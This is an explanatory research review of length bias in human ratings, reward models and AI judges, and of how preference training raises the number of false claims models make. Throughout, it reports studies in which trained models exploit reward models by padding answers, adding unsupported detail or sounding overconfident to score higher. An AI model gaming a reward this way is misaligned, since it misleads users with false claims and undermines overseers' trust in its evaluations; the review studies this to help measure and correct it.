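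An answer with a perfect 10 for accuracy beat an otherwise identical answer with a 7 only 57% of the time. Large drops in accuracy mattered much more, and an answer with a 7 won 73% of the time against one with a 3. In the input to σ, a standard deviation of length adds 0.39 and a fall in accuracy from 10 to 7 subtracts 0.29. An answer that scores 7 but is three times as long would therefore beat one that scores 10 about 52% of the time. The two would be about even if the longer one scored 6.

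This matters because the errors at issue are mostly small. A few false details in an otherwise sound answer would presumably lower its score from 10 to 7 or 8, and voters care least about differences in that part of the scale.

The comparison probably understates how much voters care about accuracy, because the accuracy scores are rough. The judge saw only the prompt and the answer, and a second AI judge agreed with it on the broad band (low, middle or high) for an estimated 81% of answers. Random errors in a measure usually make it look less important than it is. Experiments that plant known errors, such as the one in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, don't rely on a judge to find them.

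The same percentage increase in length also seems to matter less when answers are already long. Making a short PRISM-X answer a third longer had about the same effect on ratings as tripling the length of an Arena answer. Some of the difference must come from the methods, since the PRISM-X figure does not control for accuracy or formatting. But diminishing returns would make sense, because the second sentence of an answer usually adds more than the twentieth.

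### Reversing which answer is longer

All of these figures are correlations. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the length of answers to see whether preferences changed with it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a court order or revising a contract clause, at three levels of quality labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level differed in how much depth, precision and completeness they asked for. Practising lawyers compared the results in pairs and preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time.

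The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers could have done just as well by choosing the longer answer. To find out how much length mattered, the researchers kept each excellent answer and generated a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 3,000, so the weaker answer would now be longer by the same 1,000 words. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, having already judged the original versions. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

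The researchers split the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a part *Q* for everything else, assuming that being longer helps exactly as much as being shorter hurts:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points and *Q* = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

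This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was a mistake. *JudgmentBench* cautions that length and quality may be linked in legal work, because a better memo often considers more exceptions and counterarguments. The longer versions of the weaker answers may also have been better than the originals, because the model had room to include more analysis. The experiment changed length and content together, so it can't show which of them the lawyers rewarded.

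Two other results suggest that the lawyers relied partly on length as a shortcut. They took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, although half the pairs differed by about 600 words or more. In the original comparisons, a bigger gap in length also did not make the higher-quality answer clearly more likely to win. It won 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 66% in the quarter with the largest. If the lawyers were rewarding the extra analysis itself, 1,500 more words of it should presumably have produced a clearer preference than 200 more.

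### Is it the claims or the specificity?

None of these studies counts the claims in an answer. The closest substitute is the number of citations in *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web and cite their sources. Users favoured answers with more citations, with a weight of 0.209. A citation normally accompanies a claim, so this is consistent with users preferring more claims, but they could equally prefer evidence or answers that look well researched.

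The two PRISM studies seem to disagree on how specificity relates to ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words and found that ratings were slightly lower when the density was higher, by about half a point per standard deviation. In *PRISM-X*, an AI judge scored each conversation for concrete, tailored content rather than generic platitudes. With length held fixed, this score predicted ratings better than any other trait, with a coefficient of 4.88 compared with 2.25 for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

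The two results could both be right, because the measures differ. Advice that fits someone's situation is specific even if it contains no names or dates, and such details are of little use to people discussing their values or emotional wellbeing, as many of these participants were. Neither measure isolates the kind of specificity that most often leads to errors, such as giving an exact date when the model is reliable only about the year. Yaniv and Foster's studies of estimates are better evidence that exactness itself appeals to people, because people in them accepted some loss of accuracy in return for a more exact figure.

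There is therefore good evidence that people reward longer answers, but fairly weak evidence about what they like in them. This distinction matters less for training than it might seem, because a model that learns from such ratings has to fill the extra length with something, and in a factual answer that will often be more claims.

### When a longer answer is the better one

Many questions need a full answer, and a rater who prefers one is not making an error. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts requests to "Explain to me like I'm five", where people usually want some length, with narrow questions such as what gives garlic its spice. In its data from online forums, the correlation between human ratings and length differed between topics such as academia, baking and legal advice. The paper's division of questions into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral"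 is less convincing because it depends on whether the longer answer was preferred, which makes the reasoning circular.

Short answers can also leave out things people need. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how models answer when they have a stored note that the user likes brief replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included 88% of decision-critical items without the note and 70% with it, while its median answer shrank from 478 words to 84. The newer GPT-6 Luna fell only from 97% to 94%. Both models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, but a rater who marked down Gemini's shorter answers would often have had a good reason.

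The strength of the preference varies with the question in the rating data too. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in open-ended ones, and it rose by 1.38 points with each standard deviation of prompt length. In the Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues found that longer answers win 60% of the time, rising to 66% for some kinds of prompt.

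The weight people give to length also varies, but only a small minority prefer shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues put the share at 9% of Arena users. In the PRISM estimates, the average weight on length is 0.23 on a common scale, with a standard deviation across people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would have a weight below zero.

Preferring long answers can suit the question and still encourage errors. Fradkin and colleagues scored prompts by the kind of answer that tends to win, giving the highest scores to those where long, heavily formatted answers do best. On prompts scoring one standard deviation above average, the penalty for inaccuracy was only 58% of its usual size, and an answer with perfect accuracy beat one scoring 7 for accuracy just 54% of the time. Some of this may come from grading errors by the AI judge, since open-ended answers are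 harder to grade. But if the pattern is real, voters penalise errors least on the prompts where they most reward long answers, and long answers have the most room for false claims.

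## How reward models and AI judges learn to favour longer answers

People moderately prefer longer answers, often for good reason. Reward models trained on their choices tend to favour length more rigidly, and training a chat model with these reward models can make its answers much longer than the average answer that raters compared.

### From a slight majority to a shortcut

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this process using three public datasets of paired answers. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, which covers technical questions, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one under a prompt meant to make it less helpful. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train Llama 7B, a small open model of the time.

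| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's agreement with the preferences | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer in the comparisons (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Average answer before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after reinforcement learning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
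| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Both can be true because a reward model that learned only to give a tiny bonus for each extra word would agree with the raters 55.7% of the time, but its scores would correlate perfectly with length. A high correlation therefore suggests that the reward model learned little from the comparisons besides a preference for length.

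Evidence from training supports this explanation. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each pair during training, and for most pairs it stayed close to zero. Where the gap was large, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher score, even when the shorter one was the preferred answer. Length is easy to detect in every pair, while judging whether an answer is right takes knowledge that a small model may lack.

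The researchers also discarded pairs of answers from the data until longer and shorter answers won about equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the reward model's preference for length (the correlation became −0.13), but its agreement with the raters fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62, so an imbalance in the data can't be the only cause of the preference.

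Reinforcement learning then amplifies whatever the reward model has learned. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. Singhal and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, at 0.04. If two answers differ only by that advantage, ideal training would multiply the odds of the longer one by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300, though real training falls well short of this.

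If the score keeps rising with length, training can also make answers longer than those in the comparisons. After training, answers averaged 36% more tokens than those in the WebGPT comparisons and about twice as many as those in RLCD. Stack's answers grew less, probably because they were already near the maximum length the researchers allowed. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of a newer open model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

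To see how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained among answers of similar length. That figure is a little uncertain because answers from before and after training overlapped so little in length. In a second run with a β three times as large, the lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain remained.

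### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length-only reward is highest at a target length *L*, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of 12 simulated raters, all AI judges, compared the trained models' answers with answers from the model before reinforcement learning. Models trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while models trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues also compared the two kinds of trained model directly, and the length-only models won 48%, 43% and 48% of the time.

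Another result suggests that the AI judges responded to more than length. When the researchers took eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though it averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only model's answers. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides the word count. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out rambling and repetition, so the model reaches the target length by writing more descriptively. If they are right, rewarding length can unintentionally reward detail. They did not check whether the added detail was true.

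These were small models trained on public data in 2023, and the researchers caution that the findings may not apply to larger commercial models.

### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in content too, so correlations can't show what a reward model responds to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated version to remove the feature again. They compared the two rewrites, instead of comparing either with the original, to keep any general effect of rewriting out of the result. For each feature, four open reward models scored both versions in 100 pairs, and three people chose between them.

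On average, the reward models chose the exaggerated version in just over 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The results varied widely by feature. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

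The figure of 33.7% is consistent with the evidence that people favour longer answers, because GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so people were mostly judging padding. People seem to reward what usually comes with length, while the reward models also give higher scores to longer answers that add little. Some of the lengthening did add content, though. In the paper's own example, the longer answer about exercise makes new claims about jogging, 30 minutes a day and a drop in cortisol. Some of the 39.4% must also be noise, since the people often disagreed.

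The reward models chose vague answers over more concrete ones about 61% of the time, which is the most surprising result if one assumes that they favour specific facts. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. To make each pair, GPT-4o turned an answer into a broad overview that touched on many aspects without explaining them, then wrote a more concrete version of similar length that went deeper into one aspect. "Supports health, and enhances well-being" is typical of the vague versions.

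This suggests that reward models respond partly to apparent coverage, meaning how many points an answer touches on, regardless of what it says about each. A model trained on such a reward would make more claims, which raises the number of errors, but broad claims are hard to get wrong, which lowers the error rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the preference for coverage may arise because raters seldom penalise statements too vague to refute. This preference would not explain why models invent exact dates.

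This result is less secure than the others for two reasons. First, the researchers judged these pairs themselves, because the questions were about language research and needed expert raters. This affects only the human side of the comparison. Second, the vague answer in the example the paper prints is a series of labelled points, and these reward models strongly favour structure, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for formatting.

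### AI judges and informative wrong answers

AI judges show a similar preference, though not all do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions written to add no new facts. Three judges favoured the expansions, while Claude slightly favoured the originals. All four nearly always rated a complete answer above a truncated one, so they had some ability to tell substance from padding.

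A judge's preference for informative answers is a bigger problem when those answers are wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges did little better than one that always chose the more informative answer without looking at the image, which would score 68% on the first set and 50% on the second.

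Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed a way to separate the two things a judge might be rewarding. They treat the quality *Q* that a judge perceives in an answer *z* to a prompt *x* as the sum of two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

*D* is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse and does not depend on length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. *H* is estimated by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the prompt.

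One study used GPT-4 as the judge and tried to vary the amount of information in an answer separately from its other qualities. Answers repeated three times were longer but contained no more information, and they lost to the originals more often than they won. Biased, contradictory and abusive answers also lost. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Ten reward models ranked them in the same order, with average scores of 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones.

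People in a human study also preferred detailed answers, which won 61.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers. The detailed answers won 56.0% of comparisons with reference answers of similar length, so matching the lengths removed about half of their lead over an even split.

The split is useful for thinking about hallucination because correctness counts towards *D* and the amount of information towards *H*. Since entropy measures surprise rather than truth, "Brandvik won a national science prize in 1961" adds about as much information mass if it is false as if it is true. The error lowers *D* if the judge detects it, but otherwise only the gain in *H* affects the judgment. Hu and colleagues did not test the effect of adding plausible false facts to an otherwise good answer. Their undesirable answers had conspicuous faults, such as contradictions or insults.

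### One false fact in a long answer

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write answers to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement into one copy of each answer and a similar true statement at the same place in another copy. A scorer passed if it gave the copy with the true statement the higher score. The researchers also varied where they inserted the statements to see whether position mattered, and they ran a parallel test with harmful statements.

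The researchers tested one scorer of each main type. GPT-4o, acting as an AI judge, did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as answers grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. A conventional reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B had much more stable accuracy as answers grew longer, but it was best at detecting errors near the end. The researchers suggest that it learned to concentrate on later text because the two sequences in a training pair begin with the same prompt.

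The detection rate therefore depends on where the error is and, for GPT-4o, on how long the answer is. A longer answer can score higher for its extra information while also making each false claim harder to catch. The test used only two scorers, both now dated, so it doesn't establish a general rule. It was also easier than real training in one respect, because the two copies differed in a single statement. When two answers differ in dozens of ways, a false date is only one of many things that affect the score.

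The rest of the benchmark is weaker evidence about length bias. Scorers must pick the best of four long answers, or the correct one of two for mathematics, and the most accurate of more than 20 scorers reached 74.9%. AI judges chose most of the preferred answers, which average 3,208 tokens against 2,741 for the rejected ones. A scorer could therefore gain some accuracy by sharing those judges' preference for length. Huang, He and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that long answers often contain more useful information. That is plausible, but scorers could still gain accuracy by favouring length itself.

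### Subtracting the effect of length

Developers can try to remove length bias from the comparisons, from the reward model or from the scores themselves. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, take the last approach, which needs no new data or retraining. They assume that a score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

$$r(x) = r^{*}(x) + b(|x|)$$

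The method first collects a large number of scored answers and records the length of each. It then fits a smooth curve through the scores, so that the curve gives the typical score at each length. Finally, it subtracts the typical score from the actual one. The corrected gap between two answers is

$$\Delta^{*} = \big[r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(|x_1|) - \hat r(|x_2|)\big]$$

where *r̂* is the height of the curve. Suppose a biography of Elna Brandvik with 2,000 characters scores 3.1 and one with 1,000 characters scores 2.7. If typical scores at those lengths are 2.9 and 2.2, the longer biography is 0.2 above its typical score and the shorter one 0.5 above, so the shorter one now wins. The calculation uses only scores and lengths. It would give the same result if all the false claims were in the shorter biography.

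The correction also assumes that longer answers are no better than shorter ones on average. They often are better, and a full correction then removes credit they deserve. To allow for this, Huang, Qiu and colleagues use an adjustable constant to remove only part of the length bonus.

Across 33 reward models, the best variant of the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3.11 points on average. The typical strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The researchers then used the original and corrected scores to choose preferred and rejected answers for DPO training. With one reward model, training on the original scores lengthened Llama 3 8B's answers from 1,967 characters to 2,404, while training on the corrected scores shortened them to 1,867. After a statistical adjustment for length, the shorter answers won 51.4%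 of an AI judge's comparisons with the benchmark's reference answers, compared with 41.8% for the longer ones.

Some other corrections have worked less well. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the most successful method compared still left a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in newer reward models trained to ignore length. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on pairs in which the padded answer was marked as worse. The models then chose longer versions 15 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0.

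### Fewer words or fewer false claims?

These studies show that corrections can shorten answers, but none counted the false claims in long answers before and after a correction, so they don't show whether corrections reduce hallucinations. Huang, Qiu and colleagues did run their trained models on eight benchmarks, but those test skills such as mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and following instructions. On these benchmarks, the correction recovered part of the performance lost in DPO training. Llama 3 8B averaged 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training with the original scores and 61.9 after training with the corrected ones.

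Kim, Oh and Lee's *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes the correction that comes closest to targeting false claims. The correction trains the reward model on two kinds of artificial pair. In one, GPT-4o-mini changes an answer's length but keeps its meaning, to show whether the reward model's original choice depended on length. In the other, GPT-4o-mini keeps the length but makes the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting information, and the reward model learns to prefer the original. A chat model trained on the corrected rewards wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained on the uncorrected rewards, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

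The corrected reward model's accuracy on a factuality test also rose, from 36.4% to 46.1%. The test measures which answers the reward model picks, so this gain doesn't show that the chat model would make fewer false claims. On ordinary chat comparisons, the reward model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, about the same as random guessing.

A simple penalty on length may make a model less reliable. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Llama 3.2 3B with a reward that fell by a fixed amount for every 100 tokens in an answer. The model's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The researchers argue that reward models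 favour several superficial features at once, so suppressing one pushes training towards the others, in this case towards sounding certain.

They also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning, including length bias, and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of shifting it elsewhere. Their trivia result does not show what happens to errors in long answers, because the number of claims and the error rate can move in opposite directions. If a correction cuts an answer from 40 claims to 20 while the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the number of errors falls from four to three, but each remaining claim is more likely to be wrong.

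## What training on these rewards does to true and false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first argued, in *FLAME*, that preference training causes hallucinations by rewarding detail. They counted the true and false claims in a model's answers before and after training, which the studies of length bias did not do. False claims increased, mostly because the answers made more claims.

### Llama-2 before and after preference training

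Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a large open model from 2023, on 3,200 human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and scored them itself from 1 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction formed a preference pair. Training on 18,454 of these pairs with DPO produced the "instruction following" model in the table below.

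The researchers tested each version of the model on biographies of 183 people, 241 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca Fact, and 141 knowledge-intensive prompts from the FAVA dataset. They checked the claims with FActScore, which probably overcounts errors, but the comparisons between versions are still informative. Each cell gives the average number of supported claims per answer, then the average number of unsupported claims. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answers to those of the instruction-following model.

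| Training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 | 27.1% |
| Then DPO for instruction following | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 50.0% |
| Then DPO for factuality | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 40.8% |
| Then DPO for both | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 | 51.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat (Meta's own version) | 23.4 / 43.6 | 22.3 / 36.4 | 28.0 / 31.3 | 66.2% |

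Training for instruction following increased both true and false claims on all three sets. Splitting the extra errors into a volume effect and a rate effect shows how much the sets differ:

| | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra claims per answer | 11.7 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Extra errors per answer | 8.2 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Volume effect | 6.5 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Rate effect | 1.7 | −1.9 | −3.3 |
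| Share of all claims with support | 44.1% → 41.3% | 36.5% → 39.8% | 45.1% → 51.2% |
| Average precision per answer | 44.7% → 42.3% | 38.6% → 41.6% | 54.4% → 52.9% |

On biographies, about 80% of the extra errors would have occurred even if the added claims had been as reliable as the old ones. On the other two sets, the claims became more reliable overall, and errors rose only because there were more claims. FAVA has just 141 prompts, so its increase of one error could also be noise. The statement that preference training "makes models hallucinate more" is therefore well supported if it means more errors, but if it means a higher error rate, it holds clearly only on biographies.

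Biographies may be the worst case because many of the 183 people are obscure. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the instruction-following model wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, with many false claims, while the version without preference training wrote a shorter one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, every version wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer answers lose precision when the model runs out of reliable facts.

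Biographies became 22% longer and contained 24% more claims. Answers to the FAVA prompts became 69% longer but contained only 17% more claims, which means much of the new text added no checkable information.

### Why average precision can fall while overall precision rises

The last two rows of the table move in opposite directions on FAVA because they weight claims differently. Lin and colleagues compute precision for each answer and then average over answers, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with eighty. Pooling all the claims instead gives each claim the same weight.

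Suppose a model gives a short answer with 5 claims, all true, and a long answer with 80 claims, 32 of them true. The answers' precision averages 70% (the mean of 100% and 40%), but only 37 of the 85 claims (44%) are true. After training, the short answer grows to 25 claims, 20 of them true, and the long one to 85, 43 of them true. Average precision falls to 65%, while the share of all claims that are true rises to 57%.

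Something similar probably happened on FAVA. Before preference training, average precision was nine points higher than the pooled figure, so the model's longer answers were much less accurate than its shorter ones. After training, the gap was less than two points. Average precision better describes a typical answer, but explaining a change in the total number of errors requires the pooled figure.

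### Adding a reward for accuracy

Lin and colleagues also created preference pairs for factuality. For instructions that call for facts, a checker with access to Wikipedia measured the share of supported claims in each sampled answer. The researchers paired the most accurate answer with the least accurate one, and discarded the pair if their instruction-following scores differed by more than half a point.

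Training on these pairs alone cut the number of errors by 11% on biographies, 34% on Alpaca Fact and 38% on FAVA. The number of true claims barely changed, falling by just over one per answer on two sets and rising by about one on the third. However, the answers were less detailed than those produced after instruction-following training, and GPT-4 Turbo chose them only 40.8% of the time.

The model trained on both kinds of pair kept nearly all the true claims that instruction-following training had added, but made 13% to 17% fewer errors than the model trained on instruction-following pairs alone. Its win rate was no lower. On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, it also made fewer errors than the model had before any preference training, despite making about six more true claims per answer.

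Biographies were again the exception. The combined model's error rate was 56%, the same as before preference training, but it made 3.5 more errors per biography, almost entirely because it made six more claims. The accuracy reward kept the claims from becoming less reliable, but it did not stop the model from adding more of them, even though over half already lacked support.

The checker behind the accuracy reward was weak, which may have limited the improvement. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking by human annotators.

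### Errors with other causes

The fine-tuned model itself scored the answers in this experiment, following a prompt that awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance, addressing a substantial part of the question, clarity and expert knowledge. No point depends on whether the claims are true. The experiment shows what happens when a reward favours complete, expert-sounding answers and ignores accuracy. It doesn't show that human raters produce the same result, since people catch at least some false claims.

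Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained on proprietary data, allows a rough comparison with commercial practice. It had the highest win rate in the table and the most errors on all three sets. Yet it made no more true claims than the instruction-following model, so something else must explain its higher win rate in GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons. Its fine-tuning data differed too, so its extra errors cannot all be attributed to preference training.

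Fine-tuning on human-written answers also added errors, and on biographies it added more than the preference training that followed (13.3 compared with 8.2). Before any fine-tuning, when given five example biographies to follow, Llama-2 70B wrote biographies with 15.3 true claims and 13.5 errors. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, it made 21.1 true claims and 26.8 errors. Some of the increase may come from the example biographies, which probably influenced how much the original model wrote.

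Lin and colleagues argue that the human-written answers contained facts the model had not learned, so training on them taught it to make claims beyond what it had learned. Kang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unfamiliar training examples. To avoid this problem, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written answers to factual instructions with answers from the original model. Errors in biographies fell to 19.5, while the number of true claims fell by about one.

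A pilot study with the smaller Llama-2 7B provides the most striking evidence. The researchers had the model write biographies with relevant Wikipedia passages in front of it, and others from memory. In tests, biographies written with the passages had 18.6 true claims and 15.9 errors, compared with 14.4 and 22.0 for those written from memory. Using the two kinds as preferred and rejected answers in DPO seems a sensible way to teach accuracy, but it had the opposite effect:

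| Llama-2 7B, writing from memory | True claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with Wikipedia | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Then DPO preferring those biographies to ones from memory | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Then DPO preferring the more accurate of its own biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 |

Errors rose by 11 per biography, and the number of true claims fell. The preferred biographies were more accurate than the rejected ones and made slightly fewer claims in total, so a preference for more claims can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned to write as if it had access to Wikipedia. Human raters could cause the same problem by preferring accurate, well-researched answers that contain facts the model does not know.

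The two causes are still distinct. Applying instruction-following DPO to the model fine-tuned partly on its own answers raised errors in its biographies from 19.5 to 28.7, a larger increase than before. Errors on the other two sets hardly changed. The full method, which combines the improved fine-tuning with both kinds of preference pair, ended with 25.9 true claims and 28.5 errors on biographies.

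### Changing only the reward

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of a reward's effect by holding everything else fixed. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, using the same 4,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning method for every reward. Half the prompts came with a document to answer from, and the other half were real users' requests without one.

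Two of their measures need defining. The support score *G* is 1 if an AI judge finds support for every factual sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Coverage, *C*, measures how many of the points on a checklist the answer includes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash drafted a checklist for each prompt, marking each point as required or optional, and a third model merged the drafts. If an answer covers *r* of *R* required points and *o* of *O* optional ones, its coverage is

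$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r}{R} & \text{if } r < R \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o}{O} & \text{if } r = R \end{cases}$$

An answer that includes four of five required points scores 0.64 whatever else it contains. One that includes all five and half of the optional points scores 0.9. Without optional points, the maximum is 0.8. This rewards detail more carefully than a word count does, because irrelevant additions earn nothing. But a score based on coverage alone doesn't penalize errors, even though the judge is also told to label every unsupported sentence.

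The researchers compared five rewards:

- **Support only:** *G*
- **Support and detail:** *G* + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) + 0.1*W*, where *F* is the number of supported sentences and *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model
- **Support and coverage:** 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*
- **Support, coverage and preference:** 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*W*
- **Coverage only:** *C*

The second of these adapts the reward that Chen and colleagues designed for factual reasoning.

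The results below are averages over four sets of factual prompts. A claim here is a whole factual sentence, which can contain several atomic facts. "Clean" is the share of answers in which every claim is supported. "Expected" is what that share would be if training had changed only the number of claims.

| Reward | Qwen claims | Qwen clean | Expected | Llama claims | Llama clean | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
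| Before training | 16.0 | 21.4% | | 19.4 | 20.6% | |
| Support only | 11.7 | 41.2% | 32% | 8.6 | 51.2% | 50% |
| Support and detail | 19.9 | 30.8% | 15% | 8.9 | 49.6% | 48% |
| Support and coverage | 23.0 | 25.8% | 11% | 17.3 | 49.9% | 24% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 24.9 | 27.3% | 9% | 17.8 | 38.2% | 23% |
| Coverage only | 36.0 | 9.7% | 3% | 34.5 | 14.9% | 6% |

The expected values use the formula for error-free answers, *P* to the power *T*. For Qwen before training, *P*¹⁶ = 0.214, which gives a precision of about 91% per claim. At the same precision, the share of clean answers with 36 claims would be

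$$0.214^{36/16} \approx 0.03$$

Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims and cut the share of clean answers by more than half. With that many extra claims, the share would have fallen even further if precision had stayed the same, so the drop is not evidence that individual claims became less reliable. The same is true for the Llama model.

It also does not show that the claims became more reliable. If errors cluster in difficult answers, the formula overstates how much extra claims should reduce the share of clean answers, and some loss of precision could be hidden in the 9.7%. The training curves for Qwen give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues found that support for individual claims changed much less than coverage or the share of clean answers. Both results suggest that the share of clean answers fell mainly because answers contained more claims.

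One of the starting figures is also doubtful. On biographies written without source material, the untrained Qwen produced clean answers about 10% of the time and had a coverage of 0.39. Every trained version scored close to zero on both measures, whatever the reward, which suggests an error in the untrained model's result. If the true share of clean biographies were zero, the starting average would be 18.9% instead of 21.4%, and the drop after training on the coverage reward would be slightly smaller.

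Rewarding support alone had the opposite problem, because a model could easily score higher by writing less. At 91% precision, a 16-sentence answer from Qwen has a 21% chance of earning the reward, while an 8-sentence answer has a 46% chance. In early runs, the Llama model's answers shrank within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

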